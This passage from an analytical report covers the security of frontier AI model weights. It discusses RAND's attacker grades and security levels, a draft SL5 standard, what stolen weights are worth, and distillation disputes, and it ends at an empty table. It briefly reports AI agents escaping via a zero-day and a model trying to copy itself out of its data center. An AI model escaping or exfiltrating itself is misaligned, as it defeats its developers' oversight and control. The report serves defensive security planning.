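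Finally, the vendor bears much of the loss. A television company that underestimates pirates loses subscribers, so it has good reason to correct the mistake. This incentive weakens when someone else bears the loss. Anderson and Kuhn mention a marketing director at a smart-card company who said customers didn't demand anything really sophisticated. The director may have read the market correctly, but customers can only demand protection against losses they know about and expect to bear.

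### Why most people escape attack

The same economics explain why most of the internet's about two billion users around 2011 appeared to come through each year unharmed, even though many neglected basic precautions. If an attacker needs only one weak point and nearly everyone has several, far more people should have been victims.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that an attacker who targets everyone at once has to make a profit on average across the whole population, so one user's carelessness matters much less than the combined effort of all users. Its example is a password based on the name of the user's dog. Knowing the name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. To use invented numbers, suppose each name takes a dollar's worth of work to learn, and one in 10,000 opens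 an account from which the thief can take $1,000. For a million names, the thief spends $1 million to steal $100,000, and doubling the number of targets would double the loss.

Criminals therefore prefer what Herley calls scalable attacks, whose cost rises much more slowly than the number of victims. For example, sending two million spam messages costs very little more than sending one million. These attacks reach nearly everyone, but they also alert defenders and attract competing criminals. Attacks that require physical proximity or research on each victim are not scalable, and Herley finds that most types of attack fall into this non-scalable group.

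An attacker who puts effort into each target has to choose targets well. Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one success in every twenty attempts. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among other people. By comparison, in the medical figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it, and researchers had decades and huge numbers of cases to develop that test. A criminal without a comparable method will miss most of the people worth robbing.

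Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that effort on individual targets pays only when value is visible and a few targets hold most of it. Wealth and fame meet both conditions, so the targeted attacker goes after those few and ignores almost everyone else.

Language models are weakening this protection for ordinary people. Carlini and colleagues tested several on the Enron emails, half a million messages to and from 150 employees of the failed energy company. A standard scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct. The standard tool cost $1.50 to run. The cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee, and can also search the mail for blackmail material. Cheap automated reading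 lowers *c* in the formula and may raise *v*, so attackers can profit from people who were not worth attacking before. Hetzel and colleagues likewise doubt that Herley's view of personalized attacks as unprofitable still holds.

### A single valuable target

None of this protection extends to the weights of a frontier model. The companies that train such models are few and well known, so a thief doesn't have to search two billion people for a valuable target. The value is also concentrated, which suits a targeted attack. Herley accepts that the older approach, in which the defender has to block every possible attack, remains appropriate where the stakes are high enough. If an asset were infinitely valuable, its owner couldn't neglect any defense.

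Schechter and Smith say that directly comparing the loot with the cost of breaking in works for insiders, whose crime usually has one target and happens once. Weights are also a single target, which simplifies the arithmetic in one respect, because the thief doesn't need thousands of copies to recover the fixed cost. But the comparison reassures the defender only when the loot is small. If stolen weights were worth a hypothetical $2 billion to a thief, an operation with a 5 percent chance of success would have an expected gain of $100 million.

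The difficulty of turning access into money may also disappear, because a company or government that wants to run the model has what it wants once it has a working copy and the computers to run it. Such a thief can also exploit weaknesses that mass attackers ignore. Schechter and Smith expect competitors to look for mistakes in how one organization has configured and combined its systems, since they don't need a method that works anywhere else.

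The risk of discovery also deters a serial thief more than one who wants only a single file. Doubling the chance that a break-in reveals the method halves a serial thief's expected earnings, because it reduces the number of future victims. A thief who wants only one file no longer needs the flaw after stealing it, so it does not matter if the defenders then find and repair it.

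## How do the security levels for model weights grade attackers?

The current vocabulary of security levels for model weights comes from RAND (2024), which Sella Nevo and five colleagues published in May. AI companies had begun to promise stronger security for more capable models, and their policies often named the attackers a model should withstand, but RAND found that the policies did not yet define concrete security measures. General frameworks did not help much either. The one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets each organization define its own requirements, so companies can disagree widely about what it takes to stop the same attacker. RAND thought this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but not when a theft would affect the rest of society.

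### Five grades of attack

RAND sorts attacks into five grades, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matches each to a security level (SL1 to SL5). It defines each grade by comparing an operation with a team of a certain size, skill and budget.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Expertise | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Limited professional expertise in information security | No attack infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely stop them |
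| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced security professionals | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources and less expertise but significant access | SL3 can likely stop them |
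| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Experience in several professions, including hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4 can likely stop most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Years ahead of public knowledge in those professions | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades; the same state resources | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

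The grades describe operations, and one attacker can run operations of several grades. A capable hacker group's operation is OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, and OC3 when it commits months of work to one target. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. A developer that worries about a particular state therefore has to judge how badly that state wants the weights.

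Few states could afford an operation at the OC5 limit of $1 billion. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations each year. Even the higher figure is less than the cost of one such operation.

The budgets of state operations look small for the number of people involved. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 each, which would barely pay their salaries. The budget leaves out the tools, networks and legal protection the state already has, so anyone who grades attackers by budget alone will underestimate states.

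The headcounts measure capability, so a small team with excellent tools can run an OC4 operation. This matters more as AI does more of the work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) gave the early example of someone using OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 exploited a zero-day on their own. The definitions can still apply after such changes, but their examples may not, because a hobbyist with a strong model may no longer be an OC1 attacker.

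RAND describes the grades as thresholds on a continuum, and some of the gaps between them are wide. From OC4 to OC5, the number of people rises tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. An operation with 300 people and $100 million is far smaller than the largest operations in OC5, but it exceeds the limits of OC4, so a system built to SL4 offers no assurance against it.

### How experts scored 38 attacks

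To work out what each level needs, RAND estimated which grades of operation could carry out each of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. RAND included an attack if it found a successful real-world case, if most experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts said that secret cases existed. When the evidence was indirect, RAND looked for a similar attack to show that the approach was feasible.

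The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, six were government national security staff, and six came from the security industry. Only two specialized in insider threats, although the experts generally agreed that insiders posed a significant risk.

Each attack received a score from 1 to 5 for each grade. The score is an estimate of how likely a single operation of that grade is to carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 defenses. To succeed, an attack only has to bring the attacker closer to the weights. Using a software flaw to take control of an office computer, for example, counts only if that computer leads toward the weights. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to try. A criminal gang that had the weapons to storm a data center but would never take the risk should score low for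 an armed break-in.

Any attack that scored above 1 required a defense. If an attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, for example, the measures against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and its own staff has no reason to prepare for these eight, and RAND suspected that many companies were not considering them.

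Real cases are good evidence that an attack is possible. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the software's maker had released a fix. In another case, attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky, which shows that even security specialists are vulnerable. But such cases don't show how many similar attempts failed, so they can't establish a success rate.

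RAND relied on judgment to score the attacks. The researchers showed experts tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to discuss them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Some gave ranges or verbal comments, so the final scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. A one-point difference therefore means little between 3 and 4, but it matters more between 1 and 2 because it can move a defense from one level to another.

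The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, and less about OC4 and OC5, physical intrusion, human intelligence and supply chains. Two of the most disputed subjects were side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions, and access to large numbers of zero-days. Such capabilities distinguish states from criminals, so the scores are least reliable where they determine what SL4 and SL5 must include.

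The scores also assume a victim with SL1 defenses, so they can be used to identify the attacks that SL4 has to address, but not to estimate how often an OC4 operation would fail against a company that had reached SL4. RAND decided what each level contains by repeatedly consulting experts, considering how measures interact and the need for backups when one fails.

### From SL3 to SL5

The two lowest levels are mainly good ordinary security. At SL1, a company relies on standard commercial products and cloud providers. At SL2, it applies industry best practice everywhere and keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level.

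From SL3 upward, the measures become specific to a valuable file and a determined thief. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage with hardware limits on the output rate | Completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Use of the weights | Software interfaces that make copying difficult; approval by more than one person | Specialized hardware for all external interfaces; confidential computing | Strict limits on connections to the isolated network |
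| Buildings | Guarded or locked data centers; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards; no devices near the storage; some protection against eavesdropping | Supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections |
| People | Insider threat program | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and those who handle sensitive material |
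| Suppliers | Software inventory; security-minded hardware purchasing | Audits of the code in hardware; strict list of permitted applications | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
| Testing | Well-funded attack exercises by an elite outside team | Repeated attempts to steal the weights; testers with experience of intelligence agencies | Active search for zero-days |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

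At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a software flaw it doesn't know about. It therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. This also helps against outsiders who steal an employee's login.

At SL4, the company enforces its rules in hardware at the most critical points instead of trusting software. One example is confidential computing, in which the processor protects data while using it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the data. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement for the security of model weights, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

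RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. No off-the-shelf product could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and some of the required equipment did not exist. RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community.

The number of independent layers doubles from one level to the next because a state may be able to defeat several defenses with tools nobody else knows about. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, two layers would reduce the overall chance to 25 percent, four to about 6 percent and eight to about 0.4 percent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator could switch off six of the eight, an attacker who bribed that person would face only two layers and have a 25 percent chance of getting through.

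The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Interfaces that make copying difficult can ease that conflict.

### IBM's classes on RAND's scale

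IBM's Class I, the clever outsiders, corresponds only roughly to OC1 and OC2. Anderson and Kuhn assigned Kuhn's attack on the DS5002FP chip to Class I, yet on balance Kuhn belongs somewhere between OC2 and OC3. His $300 of equipment would fit the OC1 budget, but he worked for up to three months, longer than the several weeks that RAND allows at OC2, and his skill exceeded what the OC1 description suggests.

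IBM's Class III, funded organizations, covers three of RAND's grades. A criminal syndicate with ten professionals and $1 million belongs in OC3, an ordinary state operation in OC4, and a state's top-priority operation in OC5. The largest budget across these grades is a thousand times the smallest. IBM could put all these attackers in one class because it had decided not to defend against any of them. A model developer that wants to resist criminal gangs but doubts it can resist a state's best effort needs to distinguish between the two.

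Insiders fit least well into a ranking of attackers by skill and money. IBM put them in a class of their own and assumed they had technical training. RAND's OC3 includes both insiders and criminal syndicates, although an insider may have much less skill and money than a syndicate and already has access. RAND grouped them because a robust defense against either costs about the same. The defensive measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

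An insider can also work for an outside attacker. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company, and a state can use all of these. An insider recruited by a state becomes part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, just as an engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service moves from IBM's Class II to Class III. A developer at SL3 therefore can't assume that its program covers all insiders, because it may catch a resentful employee and miss one recruited by a state.

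IBM's requirement for its own product falls between RAND's SL2 and SL3. SL2 is weaker than the requirement because it leaves out insiders, and SL3 is stronger because it includes well-funded criminal organizations.

The two schemes also assume different kinds of access. IBM's classes suit a device that the attacker can hold, while weights are usually in a data center, where guards and alarms can interrupt an attack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls model weights uniquely defensible. Nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers, and they are harder to send out secretly than an idea.

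This advantage depends on keeping the weights in the data center. Thiergart observed in May 2025 that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND also considers models that a customer runs on its own premises, where the developer can't directly supervise the machines. Those weights are in much the same position as the keys in an IBM card, and the hardware has to withstand an attacker who has time and privacy.

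### Separate levels for research ideas

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five grades of attacker to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They identified 44 attack vectors, including six new ones that matter mainly because people can communicate ideas. These six include looking over somebody's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation and learning secrets from a former employee. The newer list also omits some of the earlier 38 vectors, such as password cracking, and adds several attacks besides these six.

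The researchers also extended the scoring method. Twenty experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers then compared the two sets of judgments to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. This partly addresses a weakness in the 2024 scores, which did not measure the strength of defenses. But the experts answered yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score can therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was feasible, even if none of them expected it to succeed often.

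Some of the attacks that the experts considered feasible for every grade, including OC1, need little money or skill. They include using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so a company that spends heavily on protection against states could still lose an idea to an amateur.

Each of the five insight security levels includes the weight security measures for that level and adds others, mostly to divide information into compartments so that few people know everything.

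| Insight level | How the company divides information |
|---|---|
| 1 | No compartments; a few additions to ordinary security |
| 2 | Informal sharing only with teams that need the information |
| 3 | Formal compartments, with lists of authorized people and monitoring of what passes between them |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments, and the operating system blocks even privileged users from crossing between them |
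| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each may have its own suppliers |

The fifth level also rules out remote work on protected ideas and includes living quarters on site. These restrictions are harder on researchers than most protections for weights, because people can use a model without seeing its weights but can't develop an idea without knowing it. Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost.

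### A standard for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for SL5, the highest security level for model weights. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

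The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's requirements and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, the catalog requires organizations to have two people authorize certain actions but lets them choose which actions. The overlay adds that AI companies should focus on actions that involve protected models or their encryption keys.

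The March 2026 version contains 43 controls in ten families. Twenty of the controls belong to two families, which cover supply chains and the protection of systems and communications. Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialized chips and trained staff. They say SL5 will need many other controls, so a company could implement all 43 and still not meet SL5.

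The design puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Only approved and digitally signed code can run there, and each enclave stays in one building. The larger network can include offices in other cities if they meet the same security requirements. Connections between sites must pass through encryption devices from at least two suppliers.

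The most distinctive defense is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It should prevent theft even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attempt. The standard doesn't specify a rate, but at a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years to leave. The same connection could carry about 2,000 words of text a second, which is enough for many human readers but perhaps not for thousands of AI agents. The standard therefore suggests reducing the output, for example by sending only a model's answer without its reasoning.

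A slow connection also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because training moves large amounts of data between machines. Data above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether training can work this way, and they ask for evidence on whether long-distance connections could be made safe instead.

The standard also calls for tamper-resistant hardware, IBM's original concern. AI chips must protect a model even from someone who controls the surrounding computer or attacks the chip itself, and the standard suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering, as IBM's 4755 card erased its keys. Current commercial chips don't meet the requirement, because their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. Security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to negotiate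 with chip makers long before they buy.

Staff vetting is another unsolved problem. The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter the most secure areas without an escort. Companies would ask employees for a disclosure modeled on the US security clearance form, but they can check it only against sources that private organizations may legally use. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough against the most capable states and say government involvement may be necessary. But in the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many technical staff are not US citizens.

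The standard also lets a company's chief security officer certify the company's own facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question. The history of security chips gives reason for concern, since the DS5002FP chip had an excellent reputation until an outsider attacked it.

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data center as a distinct kind of insider, an attacker that appears in neither IBM's classes nor RAND's grades. Many defenses against states would also work against such a model, but the current version of the standard has no measures specifically for it. RAND's grades compare attackers with teams of people, so an attacker that is itself the asset has no obvious place in them.

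Since the draft, the SL5 team has been building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

### Choosing the attacker

RAND's levels classify attackers, as IBM's 1991 article did, but do not include a scoping decision like IBM's. They describe what a developer would probably need to stop an OC4 operation, but RAND says explicitly that they do not imply which security outcomes are required. The SL5 standard also leaves companies to decide which models are capable enough to need its protection.

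Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell organizations to weigh a research idea's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. This advice resembles the principle of adequate protection, which Herley criticized as too vague, and it leaves open whose estimate of the value should count.

A developer has to choose a security level before an attacker appears. The six-month activation period in the SL5 standard applies only to a company that has already spent years preparing its buildings, chips and staff. If a company waited until its model was valuable enough to attract an OC5 operation, it would have to protect the model at a lower level while it built stronger defenses.

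## What would stolen weights be worth, and to whom?

After a theft, the developer still has its model but is no longer the only one that does. The thief gains a model it might have been able to get some other way. The developer's loss and the thief's gain can differ by billions of dollars.

### What the owner stands to lose

Most public cost figures cover whole companies, so outsiders have to estimate what a single model costs. The hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give may be too low for the largest models of late 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a guide for investors, mentions a reported contract under which Anthropic rents computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. A training run that used all of it for three months would cost $3.75 billion, although Anthropic presumably needs much of that capacity to serve customers. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were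 $34 billion, according to the leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. That money paid for much more than training, so it gives only a very loose upper limit on the cost of a single model.

Revenue is a better guide to what the owner could lose. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), and Augment cites reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The company lost $42 billion in 2025, but Dina attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. The remaining $8 billion is consistent with the operating loss of more than $8 billion reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive,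 at $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The largest available figure is the value of the whole company. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Much of that value would survive a theft, because the company would still have its customers, researchers, computing contracts, the models it is developing and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it has on hand.

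The owner's loss is therefore the part of its revenue or market value that a theft would destroy. If a rival got a copy and Anthropic lost 5 percent of its revenue for four months as a result, the loss would be about $320 million at the first-quarter rate. If investors concluded that the company couldn't protect its products and cut a $1 trillion valuation by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $10 billion. Both percentages are guesses, since there is no publicly known theft to base them on, but even a small fall in valuation would make the weights worth billions to their owner.

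### What a copy is worth without the company

A thief can run one copy of a large model on few enough chips that a small company could rent them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 14 chips with 200 gigabytes each.

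A thief can use a stolen model but can't take over the owner's business without access to enough computers to serve millions of customers. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend $518 billion on computing power, and Dina reports that it largely can't cancel. Mowshowitz, writing a month later, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

Selling the file is also difficult. Banerjee doubts that a thief would profit from selling public access. In a private sale, the buyer has to trust that the seller won't sell the same file to someone else, and the price falls as soon as a better model appears.

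The value of stolen weights falls quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. These are prices for using AI, not for weights, but a thief who can soon buy the same performance cheaply has less reason to steal the weights.

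This makes it hard to plan a theft around a particular model. RAND's typical state operation, OC4, takes a year, and the model it set out to steal may be out of date by then. A patient attacker would do better to seek lasting access to the developer's network and take the newest model available once inside. That access is worth more than any one model's weights because the attacker can use it to steal the next model too.

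Some thieves have reasons to value a copy more highly. Just Security, a law and policy publication, says the US government has an interest in keeping frontier capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. An intelligence agency that runs its own copy can ask it questions without revealing them to an American company, and can remove the model's safeguards.

A rival developer could use stolen weights for research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI models improve their successors. If that works, a stolen model could speed up development of the thief's next model, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing.

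### The substitution ceiling

A rational thief won't pay more for stolen weights than it would cost to get a similar model some other way, after allowing for the extra wait. This limit is the substitution ceiling:

**ceiling = the lowest value of C + m·t among the alternatives**

Here *C* is the cost of an alternative, *t* is how many months later it would be ready, and *m* is the value to this thief of having the model one month sooner. The thief's total benefit from the model is also a limit, since no rational thief would pay more than that for any route. The cost of running the model has little effect on the comparison, because the thief needs computers either way.

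Suppose a similar model will be free to download in three months, and each month's lead is worth $2 million to the thief. The stolen weights are then worth at most $6 million to the thief, even if the owner spent $1 billion on training. The owner's spending matters only if the thief's best alternative to stealing them is to spend a similar amount. In the formula for the cost-versus-asset rule, this maximum is the upper limit on *v*, the gain from a successful attack.

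### Waiting for a free download

For many thieves, the cheapest alternative to stealing weights is to wait for an open-weight model of the same quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this wait using an index that combines several benchmarks. It takes the score of the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, and calculates how long before that date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

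The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, only 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released. Someone who had stolen Fable 5.1 on its release day would therefore have had about two months before a model with the same score was available for free.

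Other measurements suggest a longer wait. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters a great deal to both criminals and states.

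The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret ones are probably a better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work. Three months is therefore best read as the low end of the range.

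All these comparisons use publicly available models. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer keeps a model private for three months before release, a thief who steals it at the start of that period saves those three months as well.

Stealing a model to remove its safeguards is also less valuable when other models are free to download, since anyone can remove the safeguards from those. The thief gains only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the downloadable ones.

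### Distillation

A developer can distill a better model by training its own model on the better one's answers. Toner (2026) stressed in testimony to the US Senate that this is often legitimate. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way from its own larger ones, and academics distill commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

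The NSA, CISA and FBI made that accusation in a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent their requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, but gave no figures.

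An earlier accusation by Anthropic allows a rough estimate of the price. Fox News reported Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account may explain why the traffic was hard to spot. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at a price of $25 per million, the answers would have cost $800,000. A company copying Claude this way would still need to train a model on the answers, but the data would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends.

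China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' account as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "self-reliance and strength", Chan reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

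Some details in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or some of the dates may be wrong. The agencies also say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web notes is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

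Distillation may affect how soon free alternatives to stolen weights appear. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so Moonshot would have had only about five weeks to do this. It is therefore more plausible that the data was used in the final stages of training than throughout. If the agencies are right, better protection against distillation would delay free alternatives and so raise the maximum value of stolen weights.

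For some purposes, distillation is a poor substitute for stolen weights. A developer's filters apply to a distiller's questions, so someone who wants a model for cyberattacks will have trouble collecting the answers needed to train it. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers suspected distillers receive, which would make the copied data less useful.

### Training a model of one's own

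The remaining alternative is to do the work independently, and estimates of its cost vary a lot. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure for training V3 was $5.6 million. The US agencies call this misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. But Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, judged that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources".

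Only organizations with skilled researchers and large numbers of chips have this option. Theft would mainly save them time, since they will probably keep training their own models anyway.

### Three thieves

Suppose a criminal group, a rival company and a state all consider stealing the same frontier model. The group wants to find software flaws to exploit, the company wants a better product, and the state wants the model for its military and intelligence services. A similar model will be free to download in seven months, which is the upper end of the range that Barry found for the lag in cybersecurity. Distillation would cost $100 million and take four months, but the developer's filters would make the distilled model useless for cyberattacks. Training a similar model would cost $1.5 billion and take nine months. All the figures except the seven-month lag are made up.

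| Thief | Value of having the model a month sooner | Free download | Distillation | Own training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | $100,000 | $700,000 | Not suitable | $1.5 billion | $700,000 |
| Rival company | $200 million | $1.4 billion | $900 million | $3.3 billion | $900 million |
| State | $500 million | $3.5 billion | Not suitable | $6 billion | $3.5 billion |

The criminal group should pay no more than $700,000, less than the $1 million that RAND allows for an operation by a crime syndicate. Even $700,000 may be too high, because criminals can already do a lot with free models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, for roughly $1,000. A more ambitious gang that could earn an extra $10 million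 a month from the better model should pay no more than $70 million. Such a gang would be a serious threat, though its limit is far below billions of dollars.

For the rival company, distillation is the cheapest alternative and caps the value of the stolen weights at $900 million. If the developer blocked distillation completely, the cap would rise to the $1.4 billion shown for a free download, and probably higher, because competitors can download the same model and it wouldn't give the company the advantage it wants. The company would also have to hide the theft from courts, customers and its own staff, which reduces what the weights are worth to it.

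The state's best alternative costs nothing, so its whole $3.5 billion ceiling is the value it places on seven months, at $500 million a month. That value is the hardest number in the table to check, because a government may never calculate it, let alone publish it. At $50 million a month, the ceiling would be only $350 million. Above about $143 million a month, the ceiling exceeds the $1 billion that RAND allows for the largest operations. A state would also discount the ceiling for the risk of failure, so a one-in-four chance of success would reduce $3.5 billion to $875 million.

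The criminal group's low ceiling applies only if it wants to use the model itself. If it has a state as a customer, the weights are worth whatever the state will pay, and the developer faces a group with a much larger budget. The group could also demand a ransom from the developer, which could lose billions. The developer could not confirm that the group had deleted every copy, but might still pay to keep the weights from being published.

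A few thieves need the weights of one specific model. For example, if a government relies on a model, another country's intelligence service might want the weights to find inputs that make it misbehave. Neither a freely downloadable model nor one the service trained itself would be a full substitute, so the ceiling gives the developer little reassurance about such a thief.

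## Where does the rule fail when the asset is worth billions?

Suppose a state values a set of frontier weights at $5 billion and thinks an attempt to steal them has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $500 million, so any operation that costs less is worth attempting. RAND's standard state operation, OC4, costs at most $10 million. The rule therefore lets the developer ignore only the most expensive OC5 operations, those that cost between $500 million and $1 billion, which is little help if the developer couldn't stop a $400 million operation either.

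Large organizations do invest in attacks this way. An appendix to the US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes a "high-grade threat" as an adversary that organizes an attack like an industrial enterprise. It raises the equivalent of risk capital in advance and invests it in the hope of a large reward, so it can accept a high chance of failure.

### Break-even chances

An operation breaks even when its chance of success equals its cost divided by the value of the weights. The table shows this break-even chance at the full budget of each RAND grade, both for a state that values the weights at $5 billion and for the criminal group from the earlier example, which should pay no more than $700,000.

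| Grade | Largest budget | Break-even chance at $5 billion | Break-even chance at $700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
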